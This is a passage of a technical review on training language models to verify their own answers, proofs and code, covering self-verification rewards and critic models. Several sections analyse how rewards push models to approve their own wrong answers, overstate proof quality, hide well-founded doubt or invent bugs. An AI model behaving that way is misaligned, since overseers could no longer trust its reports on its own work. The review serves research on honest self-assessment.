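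Planted and real errors seem to differ in where they occur. Wu and colleagues planted errors at random points, and at most of these the model would probably have written the right step, so the wrong one stands out. A real error occurs where the model gave the wrong step a higher probability than the right one, and it may do so again on a second try, which would explain the repeated mistakes. Wu and colleagues think their results help to explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own current errors, though they didn't train a model that way for comparison. Later sections cover critics trained on inserted bugs and a teacher model that corrects a student's real errors.

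### Mistakes in pretraining data

In an older experiment, reported in *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) got much better results with planted errors. They trained models from scratch on program-generated, school-style maths problems. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then calculates it from earlier ones. The models' usual mistake was to name a quantity before working out the values it depends on. Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes of this kind into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then another attempt at the step.

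Training on solutions with a 50% chance of an inserted mistake at each step raised accuracy from 78% to about 94% on the longest medium-difficulty problems, which were longer than any in training. The comparison model was trained on the same amount of text without mistakes, so it saw more problems. Masking the mistakes during training was unnecessary. The models also didn't pick up a habit of making mistakes. When trained with a 20% insertion rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

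Ye and colleagues found that even crude mistakes planted in the training data improved accuracy. They made these by copying the name of a quantity from later in the solution to an earlier point, which takes no understanding of the problem and sometimes doesn't produce a mistake. Average accuracy over all their tests was 91.8% with no mistakes in the data, up to 95.5% with the crude ones, and up to 97.7% with the carefully made ones.

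In the same study, Ye and colleagues also measured error detection in models trained only on correct solutions. They trained a probe, a small add-on that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether the quantity just named could be calculated yet. The probe was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but it recognised only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made. The lower figure is the one that applies to a model's own errors, although Ye and colleagues describe error detection as easy. When they used the probe to make a model back up and try again, accuracy on the longest problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

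Several differences could explain why planted errors worked here and not for Wu and colleagues. One is the amount of training. Ye and colleagues started with a model pretrained on correct solutions, which had an average accuracy of 91.8%. Fine-tuning it with LoRA on solutions with mistakes inserted at the 20% rate left accuracy between 85.2% and 92.9%, while training all the weights on as much new text as in the original pretraining raised it to 96.9%. Another difference is the kind of error. Their problems had only one common mistake, which the model could check for by looking back at what it had already calculated, and the marker came before any calculation had gone wrong. Some of the gain may also come from making fewer errors instead of detecting more, because the experiments measured final accuracy and a model can learn from the inserted mistakes which steps to avoid.

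LoRA failed here but reduced the blind spot by 76% in Tsui's study, perhaps because the two studies tested different kinds of errors. Tsui tested the fine-tuned model on errors that others had put in its reply, while Ye and colleagues tested theirs on errors it made itself on new problems. Tsui doesn't report how many of its own errors the fine-tuned Llama caught. It may have caught few, since the small Qwen model flagged 94% of planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of real ones.

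## Training models to grade their own answers and proofs

PAG rewarded the model for its answers and for its verdict on its first answer. It improved error detection much more than SCoRe, which rewarded only the answers. Two later projects train models to judge their own work as a goal in itself, one on maths problems with a known final answer and the other on proofs.

### Turning a model's answers into verification data

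In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge their own answers, without rewarding them for solving problems. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and about 17,000 maths problems with known answers.

At each step, the current model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a program labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known correct answer. Chen and colleagues keep 128 of these 1,024 answers. They drop malformed and overlong answers, and every problem on which all of the model's answers were wrong. They then choose equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems.

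The equal split matters because a model that gets 75% of its problems right could judge 75% of its answers correctly by approving them all. On the balanced set, approving everything scores only 50%.

The model then sees a problem with one of the selected answers and writes eight separate verdicts on it. Each verdict earns

r = 1 if it matches the label, 0 if it does not

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each verdict with the others on the same answer:

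advantage = (r − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r

Suppose the answer is wrong and two of the eight verdicts are accurate. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that answer.

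These data are on-policy, so the model practises on errors it currently makes rather than on planted ones. But Chen and colleagues drop the problems that the model always gets wrong, reasoning that these are usually too hard to teach it much. So if a misconception leads the model to a wrong answer every time, the model never practises detecting that error.

Chen and colleagues also combined this training with ordinary training on solving, in two ways. In one, the model trains for 400 steps on judging and then 600 on solving. In the other, after every few steps of solving, it trains on judging the answers it has just produced. An earlier method, from *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), trains both skills within every step. Chen and colleagues kept them apart because they think solving dominates the training when the two are mixed.

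### Judging and solving, measured separately

The table gives each model's average accuracy at solving problems from six maths benchmarks and its accuracy at judging solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes.

| Model | Training | Judging accuracy | Solving accuracy | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
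| 1.5B | none | 45.6% | – | – |
| 1.5B | solving only | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| 1.5B | judging only | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 1.5B | alternating | – | 22.7% | – |
| 3B | none | 59.8% | – | – |
| 3B | solving only | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3B | judging only | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 3B | alternating | – | 29.4% | – |
| 7B | none | 64.5% | – | – |
| 7B | solving only | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
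| 7B | judging only | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |
| 7B | alternating | – | 40.3% | – |

All three models became better at judging after being trained to do it, but the gain shrank from 16.7 points in the smallest model to 5.0 in the largest. The smallest model started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so part of its gain may come from learning to give a usable verdict at all.

These figures don't measure how well the model detects its own errors, because another model wrote the solutions. Chen and colleagues plot how accurately the 1.5B model judges its own answers during training. Accuracy rises when the model is trained on judging but not when it is trained on solving. They also tested whether the verdicts help the model choose among 32 answers to the same problem. Adding the judging-trained model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 (500 problems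 from MATH) and from 25.8% to 27.2% on the harder OlympiadBench. With verdicts from the model trained only on solving, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on MATH500 and rose by 0.2 on OlympiadBench. So the trained verdicts contain some information about whether the model's own answers are correct, but the gain on MATH500 is only six problems.

In another test, the models had to continue partly finished solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The 7B model trained on judging reached the right answer much more often than the other two versions. However, models can find planted errors much easier to catch than real ones.

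More surprisingly, models that received no reward for solving problems ended up about as accurate at solving them as models trained only to solve, with much shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues think the trained models recognise when something is probably wrong and check only then, instead of only appearing to check. The short solutions fit this explanation but don't establish it, because a model that never trained on solving also had less reason to develop long solutions.

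The comparison also omits the untrained models' solving accuracy. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.8% on MATH500 for the same untrained 7B model. Chen and colleagues report 74.7% after training on judging and 70.9% after training on solving, so the judging-only model may have scored higher on this test because it kept its original accuracy while the other model lost some. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the untrained model solved 10.0%, compared with 19.4% after training on judging and 16.3% after training on solving, which looks like a real improvement. These comparisons are rough because the two groups sampled answers differently.

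Alternating between training on solving and training on judging beat training on solving alone by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points, listed from the smallest model to the largest. It takes extra computation, and in the 3B model it did no better than training on judging alone.

### Whether learning to solve improves checking

Chen and colleagues argue that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. Their table supports this for the two smaller models. In the 7B model, training only on solving raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 from training on judging. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker in larger models, at least when judging another model's solutions.

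Pan and colleagues provide figures for models judging their own answers. In their method, FABSVer, the model writes a solution and a verdict on it in one reply, and a single reward covers both:

| Solution | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | "correct" | 1 |
| right | "incorrect" | 0.5 |
| wrong | "incorrect" | 0.25 |
| wrong | "correct" | 0 |

This reward is biased towards approval. If q is the chance that the solution is right, the model earns q on average for the verdict "correct" and 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q) for "incorrect". The two are equal at q = 1/3, so the model earns more by approving a solution unless it is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. Early in training, the models called nearly all of their answers correct, but the reward for verdicts still rose because the answers were improving. The models began to pick out their errors only when that improvement slowed.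 Pan and colleagues describe this sequence as free-riding followed by forced learning.

The next table compares a 7B FABSVer model with one trained only to solve problems. The last column gives the accuracy the FABSVer model would get if it always gave the same verdict, using whichever of the two verdicts scores higher.

| Test | Solving-only: solved | Solving-only: judged correctly | FABSVer: solved | FABSVer: judged correctly | Best constant verdict |
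|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| Minerva | 34.2% | 37.3% | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

The solving-only model's judging accuracy stays close to its solving accuracy on almost every test, as it would if the model approved nearly every answer. Averaged over the five tests, it correctly judged 46.6% of its answers, compared with 50.5% before any training. Solving-only training raised this average in the 1.5B and 3B models, but only to a few points above their solving accuracy, so most of the rise probably comes from having more right answers to approve.

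FABSVer clearly beats a constant verdict on three of the five tests. On MATH500, the model must have flagged at least 48% of its wrong answers. Right answers account for at most 77.4 of the 88.3 points, so at least 10.9 must come from the 22.6% of answers that were wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 19% on Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions.

High judging accuracy on hard tests can be misleading. The 1.5B FABSVer model correctly judged whether its AIME answers were right 91.7% of the time, but it solved only 4.6% of the problems, so calling every answer wrong would have scored 95.4%. The model may still have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this accuracy figure isn't evidence of it.

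*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, RISE, that also trains solving and judging together. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, the 7B RISE model judged 69.2% of its answers correctly on average and solved 42.9% of the problems, while FABSVer reached 73.7% and 44.1%. In both methods, rewarding the verdict had a large effect on judging and a small one on solving.

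### Grading proofs that have no final answer

All of this training depends on comparing a model's answer with a known one, but a proof has no final answer to compare. Even when a problem has a known answer, a solution can reach it through bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and grade them itself, building up the training signal in stages.

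They first needed a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a mostly sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier reads a proof, describes any flaws and predicts the score. Its reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

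where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the reply has the required parts and 0 if not.

This reward ignores the description of the flaws. If a proof deserves 0 because it relies on a false lemma, the verifier could flag a correct step elsewhere, give the proof 0 and receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the grade. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward.

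With the meta-verifier in place, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so the flaws it reported were more often real. The accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself supplied the quality ratings, so some of the rise may reflect training the verifier against it.

The meta-verifier can't penalize missed flaws, because it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score term, 1 − |s′ − s|, penalizes missed flaws.

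### The reward for an honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model, the generator, to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it to write a proof followed by a self-assessment, with the reward

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the score that the generator gives itself.

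Suppose the generator writes a proof that uses a lemma whose conditions aren't met, and the verifier gives the proof 0. If the generator points out the misuse and gives itself 0, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it reports no flaws and gives itself 1, the score term is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0, and it earns nothing. Repairing the proof and grading it correctly would earn 1, much more than admitting the flaw. The table compares this case with others, assuming correct formatting.

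| Verifier's score | Generator's score for itself | Flaw reported by the generator | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | real | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | real | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | invented | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |

For a minor flaw, claiming perfection costs only 0.12. If the generator suspects a flaw but can't find it, claiming perfection can even pay more than caution, because a low grade needs a real flaw to support it. Suppose the generator puts the chance of a fatal flaw at 60%, with a 50% chance of identifying it correctly if it exists. Grading itself 0 would add an average of 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072 to its reward, while grading itself 1 would add 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The reward therefore encourages reports of errors that the model can locate, and discourages reports of well-founded but vague doubt. (The section on RLCR covers rewards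 for stating such doubt as a number.)

The generator's instructions also call for disclosure. Under them, the generator may present issues it could not resolve, and the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct. This training therefore covers both detection and disclosure, whereas Chen and colleagues' covers only detection.

### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples of them. Labelling by hand became slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

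1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the flaw counts as real if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that passes, the proof gets 1.
5. In any other case, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to experts.

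Automatic labelling works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and because repeated attempts catch flaws that a single reading usually misses. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

The model got its strongest results from a search that used a lot of computation. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored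 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

These scores measure the quality of proofs, and much of the success may be due to the search. The evidence about self-grading is weaker. The model produced 32 proofs for each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. The proofs it rated highest were much better than its average proof, so its grades help distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones. However, the final verifier, which came from the same training process, scored the proofs in this test. Shao and colleagues also report that on problems the model did not fully solve, it "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs", which is very close to what an honest report requires. But it failed to fully solve only four of the 24 problems across the three competitions, so if the remark refers to those, it is based on very few cases.

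### Is checking easier than solving?

Both projects rely on the idea that a model can recognise a wrong answer even when it can't produce the right one. This is plainly true for some tasks. Solving a hard Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Similarly, one bad step is enough to reject a proof. For other tasks, checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. To check which treaty ended a war, a model needs to know which treaty it was.

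One objection to self-grading is that the same misconception can affect both a model's solution and its check. If the model treats a lemma as true in every case when it isn't, it will misuse the lemma and then approve the step for the same reason. Even if checking is generally easier than solving, it could still fail on the errors the model makes.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide evidence for both. They tested 37 models, none of them specially trained to check answers, on nine kinds of task. Their main measure is

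verifier gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier approves 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones, then 83% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 23 points over the original 60%. A verifier that approves every answer has a gain of zero.

Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems than for common sense, specialist science and other questions that depend on knowledge. They were also small for matrix multiplication, as expected for a task where checking takes about as much work as solving.

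Models gained little on any task from checking their own answers, and gained the most from checking answers from a different family of models. Better solvers were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Across 132 pairs of different models, the more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one approved the other's wrong answers. Shared misconceptions would produce this correlation, but similar models may also be alike in other ways that could explain it.

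Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checks may also have done poorly because the models had already checked their work while writing their solutions. Models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively, compared with 1% to 2% for older models. If these phrases reflected real checks, the models had already removed the easy errors, so a second check by the same model had mostly hard ones left to find.

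Shao and colleagues' results suggest that misconceptions are only part of the problem. Their generator started from the verifier's weights, yet it approved proofs of its own in which the verifier easily found flaws. It seems to have had much of the ability to find such flaws but not to have applied it to its own work, rather like the models in Tsui's blind-spot test. Rewarding the generator for assessing its own proofs accurately can correct this.

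This training can't correct a flaw that the verifier misses. If the verifier wrongly gives a proof a score of 1, a generator that notices the fatal flaw and scores itself 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns 1, so training discourages honest reports. The automatic labels have a similar weakness. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. But if a misconception makes the chance zero, no number of analyses will find the flaw, and the proof enters the training data labelled as perfect. Expert labels could correct this in the early rounds, but the last two rounds had none.

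Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, noticed that a model that can't find the flaw in its solution often can when it also sees a correct one. On hard problems, models seem to miss errors because they don't know the solution, which weakens the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wu and Raghunathan had one copy of the model judge answers with the correct solution in view. They trained another copy, which saw only the problem and the answer, to match the first copy's verdicts and explanations, and also rewarded accurate verdicts. The trained verifier doesn't need a correct solution.

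Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier in a loop where Qwen3-8B answers, the verifier approves the answer or explains what is wrong, and Qwen3-8B tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that Qwen3-8B originally solved sometimes, but less than a fifth of the time, accuracy reached 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts, much as Chen and colleagues did, helped only marginally. Adding a reward from a meta-verifier also had little effect, but they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so this was not a full test of that method.

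Wu and Raghunathan measured the verdicts as well as final accuracy, which doesn't measure detection, for the reasons given for SCoRe. When the trained and untrained verifiers approved the same share of answers, the trained verifier's approvals were right three to five times as often. This is good evidence that training can overcome some shared misconceptions, and the useful information, correct solutions, came from outside the model. They also found that training Qwen3-8B only to solve problems made it very slightly better at checking its own answers, which fits the weak and uneven effect in the other two studies.

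### Evidence beyond mathematics

Chen and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues all trained and tested their models on mathematical tasks. Minerva, which includes science questions, was the closest any of them came to another field, and the 7B FABSVer model correctly judged fewer than half of its answers there.

Wu and Raghunathan applied their method to questions in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. On questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one. On somewhat easier questions, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 42.4%. These gains are larger than those in maths and suggest that the method isn't specific to maths. But they come from applying the same method to science questions, so they don't show that a verifier trained on maths can find errors in science.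 Wu and Raghunathan leave code and open-ended reasoning for later work.

For code, *V₁* (2026) describes training a model jointly to write programs and to compare them. The model sees two of its programs for the same problem and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Training on pairs worked better than training on single programs, and the first program the model wrote was also better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The training used only pairs with at least one correct program, so, as with the problems that Chen and colleagues dropped, the model got no practice on cases where everything it had written was wrong.

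## Training critic models to find errors

A critic is a model trained to describe in writing what is wrong with an output. Unlike a verdict of "right" or "wrong", a critique can point to the faulty line and suggest a fix. The critic is usually separate from the model that wrote the output, so a good critic may catch more errors without making that model any better at detecting them.

### CriticGPT

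OpenAI's CriticGPT reviewed code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall.
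3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
4. RL trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT also exaggerated several minor issues, warning for example that opening files in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities.

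### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critic's recall, or detection rate, is the share of real errors that it reports. Its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. A critic can usually raise its recall by making more claims, but some of the extra claims will be false. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs.

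They used a search procedure to control this trade-off. In each of four rounds, the procedure makes the critic quote another passage of code and comment on it, then continues from the two drafts that the reward model scores highest. From the 28 critiques this produces, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + L × number of passages quoted

A larger L gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. L can be changed without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues didn't establish which value would help human raters most.

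CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of fifty minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. But McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, so part of the gap may come from how many claims each side made.

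The results were weaker on naturally occurring bugs, which contractors had already found in ChatGPT's unaltered code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough on this code than ChatGPT. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Still, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug, probably because raters often disagreed about critiques without a known bug to check them against.

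Testing a critic on bugs that contractors have already found reveals little about whether it can find bugs that people miss. McAleese and colleagues therefore ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. This contractor agreed that the critic had found something serious in 24% of these cases, and did not confirm a serious problem in the other 76%. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the results suggest that some of its skill carries over beyond code.

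An early version of the critic gave contractors no significant help on hard programming-contest problems. They had 20 minutes to tell a correct program from a faulty one, and the critic mostly missed the bugs.

### Rewarding successful revisions

Human ratings are slow to collect, and in 2025 several groups replaced them with automatic rewards. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, CTRL. A frozen copy of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes a program. A critic trained from the same model analyses the program, suggests changes and gives a verdict. The frozen copy then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

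Before this RL stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. Both stages used a set of 18,820 programming problems. The table shows results on CodeContests, which consists of hard contest problems. The generator alone solved 7.9% of them. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the figure here is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong programs. Calling every program wrong would give an average of 48%.

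| Critic | Average F1 of verdicts | Solved after one revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2% | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Imitation only | 68.6% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Imitation, then RL | 69.1% | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement in verdicts came from imitation training, whose examples contained the true verdicts. RL improved the verdicts by only half a point but produced most of the improvement in the programs.

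Some of that improvement may come from rewriting programs rather than finding their errors. The revised programs were less similar to the originals under CTRL than under self-critique (average similarity 0.31 versus 0.48), and a program rewritten from scratch can pass the tests even if the critic never found the original bug.

### Why this reward can leave detection weak

Suppose that a generator keeps any answer the critic approves. When the critic flags an answer, the generator revises it, which corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones. Based on the critic's evidence, answer A has a 40% chance of being right and answer B has a 60% chance. The verdicts most likely to be correct are therefore to flag A and approve B. The table shows the average reward for each choice under four reward schemes.

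| Reward | Approve A | Flag A | Approve B | Flag B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the final answer is right | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1 for an accurate verdict | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 for an accurate verdict, plus 1 if a flagged error is repaired | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

For example, flagging A under the first reward yields 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, slightly less than approving it. The first reward therefore trains the critic to approve both answers, and the second trains it to flag both. Only the rewards that include the verdict train it to treat A and B differently. As in SCoRe, the first two rewards also give no credit for detecting an error that the generator can't repair.

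Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found much the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen critic on school maths problems. Rewarding right final answers made the critic too conservative, so it helped preserve right answers but led to few corrections. Increasing the reward for corrections made it too aggressive, and it led the generator to change more right answers to wrong ones. In each case the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

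### Rewarding the verdict as well

In response, Xi and colleagues developed Critique-RL, which trains the critic in two stages. Stage I rewards only accurate verdicts. Stage II keeps that reward, adds one for a right final answer, and penalizes the critic for moving too far from its Stage I behaviour. The training problems came from MATH, GSM8K and the multiple-choice algebra set AQuA. The next table gives results for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, including a version of CTRL that Xi and colleagues trained on the same problems.

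| Critic | MATH: verdicts right | MATH: final answers right | GSM8K: verdicts right | GSM8K: final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.7% | – | 75.7% |
| Imitation only | 67.6% | 51.8% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 53.9% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% |

On MATH, the critic judged 85.2% of answers correctly. Only 45.7% of the answers were right, so it must have flagged at least 73% of the wrong ones. Final accuracy rose less on AQuA, from 63.4% to 65.8%, and the critic judged 78.1% of answers there correctly.

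Rewarding verdicts alone improved the answers less than the verdicts. In the 3B model, Stage I raised verdict accuracy on MATH from 66.5% to 78.7%, but final accuracy only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Stage II raised them further, to 82.8% and 48.6%. When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the penalty from Stage II, verdict accuracy ended at 77.7%.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combined the two rewards differently:

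R = R_verdict + λ × R_revision

R_verdict is 1 for an accurate verdict. R_revision is the share of eight revisions that are correct, and it counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic flagged it. Because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, training ran for 600 steps with λ = 0 and then for 300 steps with λ = 1. The two critics were 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, one of them trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The training problems came from a pool of about 120,000 maths questions.

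Tang and colleagues also found that a critic could give better verdicts without giving more useful feedback. On AIME 2025, imitation raised the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision only rose from 14.5% to 15.0%. However, the Qwen generator solved only 14.4% of these problems on its first try, so calling every answer wrong would have scored higher, about 86%. The R1-trained critic is better evidence because about half the answers it judged were right. Its verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, while accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

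After RL, critiques by the Qwen critic raised the generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 14.4% to 21.2%, and critiques by the R1-trained critic raised it from 49.1% to 56.3%. Most of the gain with the Qwen critic didn't depend on rewarding revisions, since accuracy reached 19.6% with 900 steps of verdict-only training. This seems to conflict with the small effect of Stage I in Critique-RL. One possible explanation is that RefCritic's critiques became much longer during RL (from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the Qwen critic), so the analysis behind each verdict also gave the generator more information to use when revising.

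RefCritic also got better at locating errors, although it was trained without labels showing where they were. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, the Qwen critic's average F1 was 68.0%, compared with 49.7% for the untrained model. The R1-trained critic reached 77.1%, up from 68.8%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained a 7B critic on labels for individual steps, and it scored 65.6% in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Their leading example shows that it can be hard to tell a real error from an invented one. In the problem, four consecutive even numbers starting with x have a sum of 4x + 12, which must be a perfect square, y². The solution claims, correctly but without proof, that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. Writing y = 2k gives x = k² − 3, and because x is even, k must be odd, which makes y − 2 and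 y + 2 multiples of 4. The untrained model approves the step. The trained critic rejects the claim itself as too strong, rather than only objecting to the missing proof, and Yang and colleagues also present the step as an error. Rewarding a critic for matching labels like this one would train it to invent errors.

### New tasks and new generators

The three methods carried over to other generators and tasks, though unevenly. CTRL's critic trained only with its own base model as the generator, but it also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model. GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and to 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.3% to 33.4%, but the untrained critic raised it to 35.4%. The trained critic could also judge work outside programming to some extent. Given pairs of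 GPT-4o answers on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, it picked the better one 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Xi and colleagues paired their 7B critic with an R1-trained generator on TheoremQA, a set of maths, science and finance questions that the critic hadn't trained on. Its verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, up from 24.4% for a critic trained only by imitation. Since the generator solved only 21.6% of the questions, calling every answer wrong would have scored 78.4%. Their critic still detected more errors than the imitation-only critic, flagging at least 38% of the wrong answers compared with at most 31%. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, verdict accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 23.0% to 46.6%.

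RefCritic trained its critic only on maths, and the gains elsewhere were smaller. On LiveCodeBench, revision using the critic's feedback raised the R1-trained generator from 51.0% to 54.1%, but revision using the generator's own untrained critiques raised it to 52.4%. The best evidence that detection carried over comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy by majority vote over 16 answers rose from 61.6% to 65.1% when the answers that the critic flagged were discarded first. The generator revised nothing in this test, so the gain must come from the critic's verdicts.

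### A code reviewer in daily use

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its programming agent. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. They deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They aim for comments with a high value of

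P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

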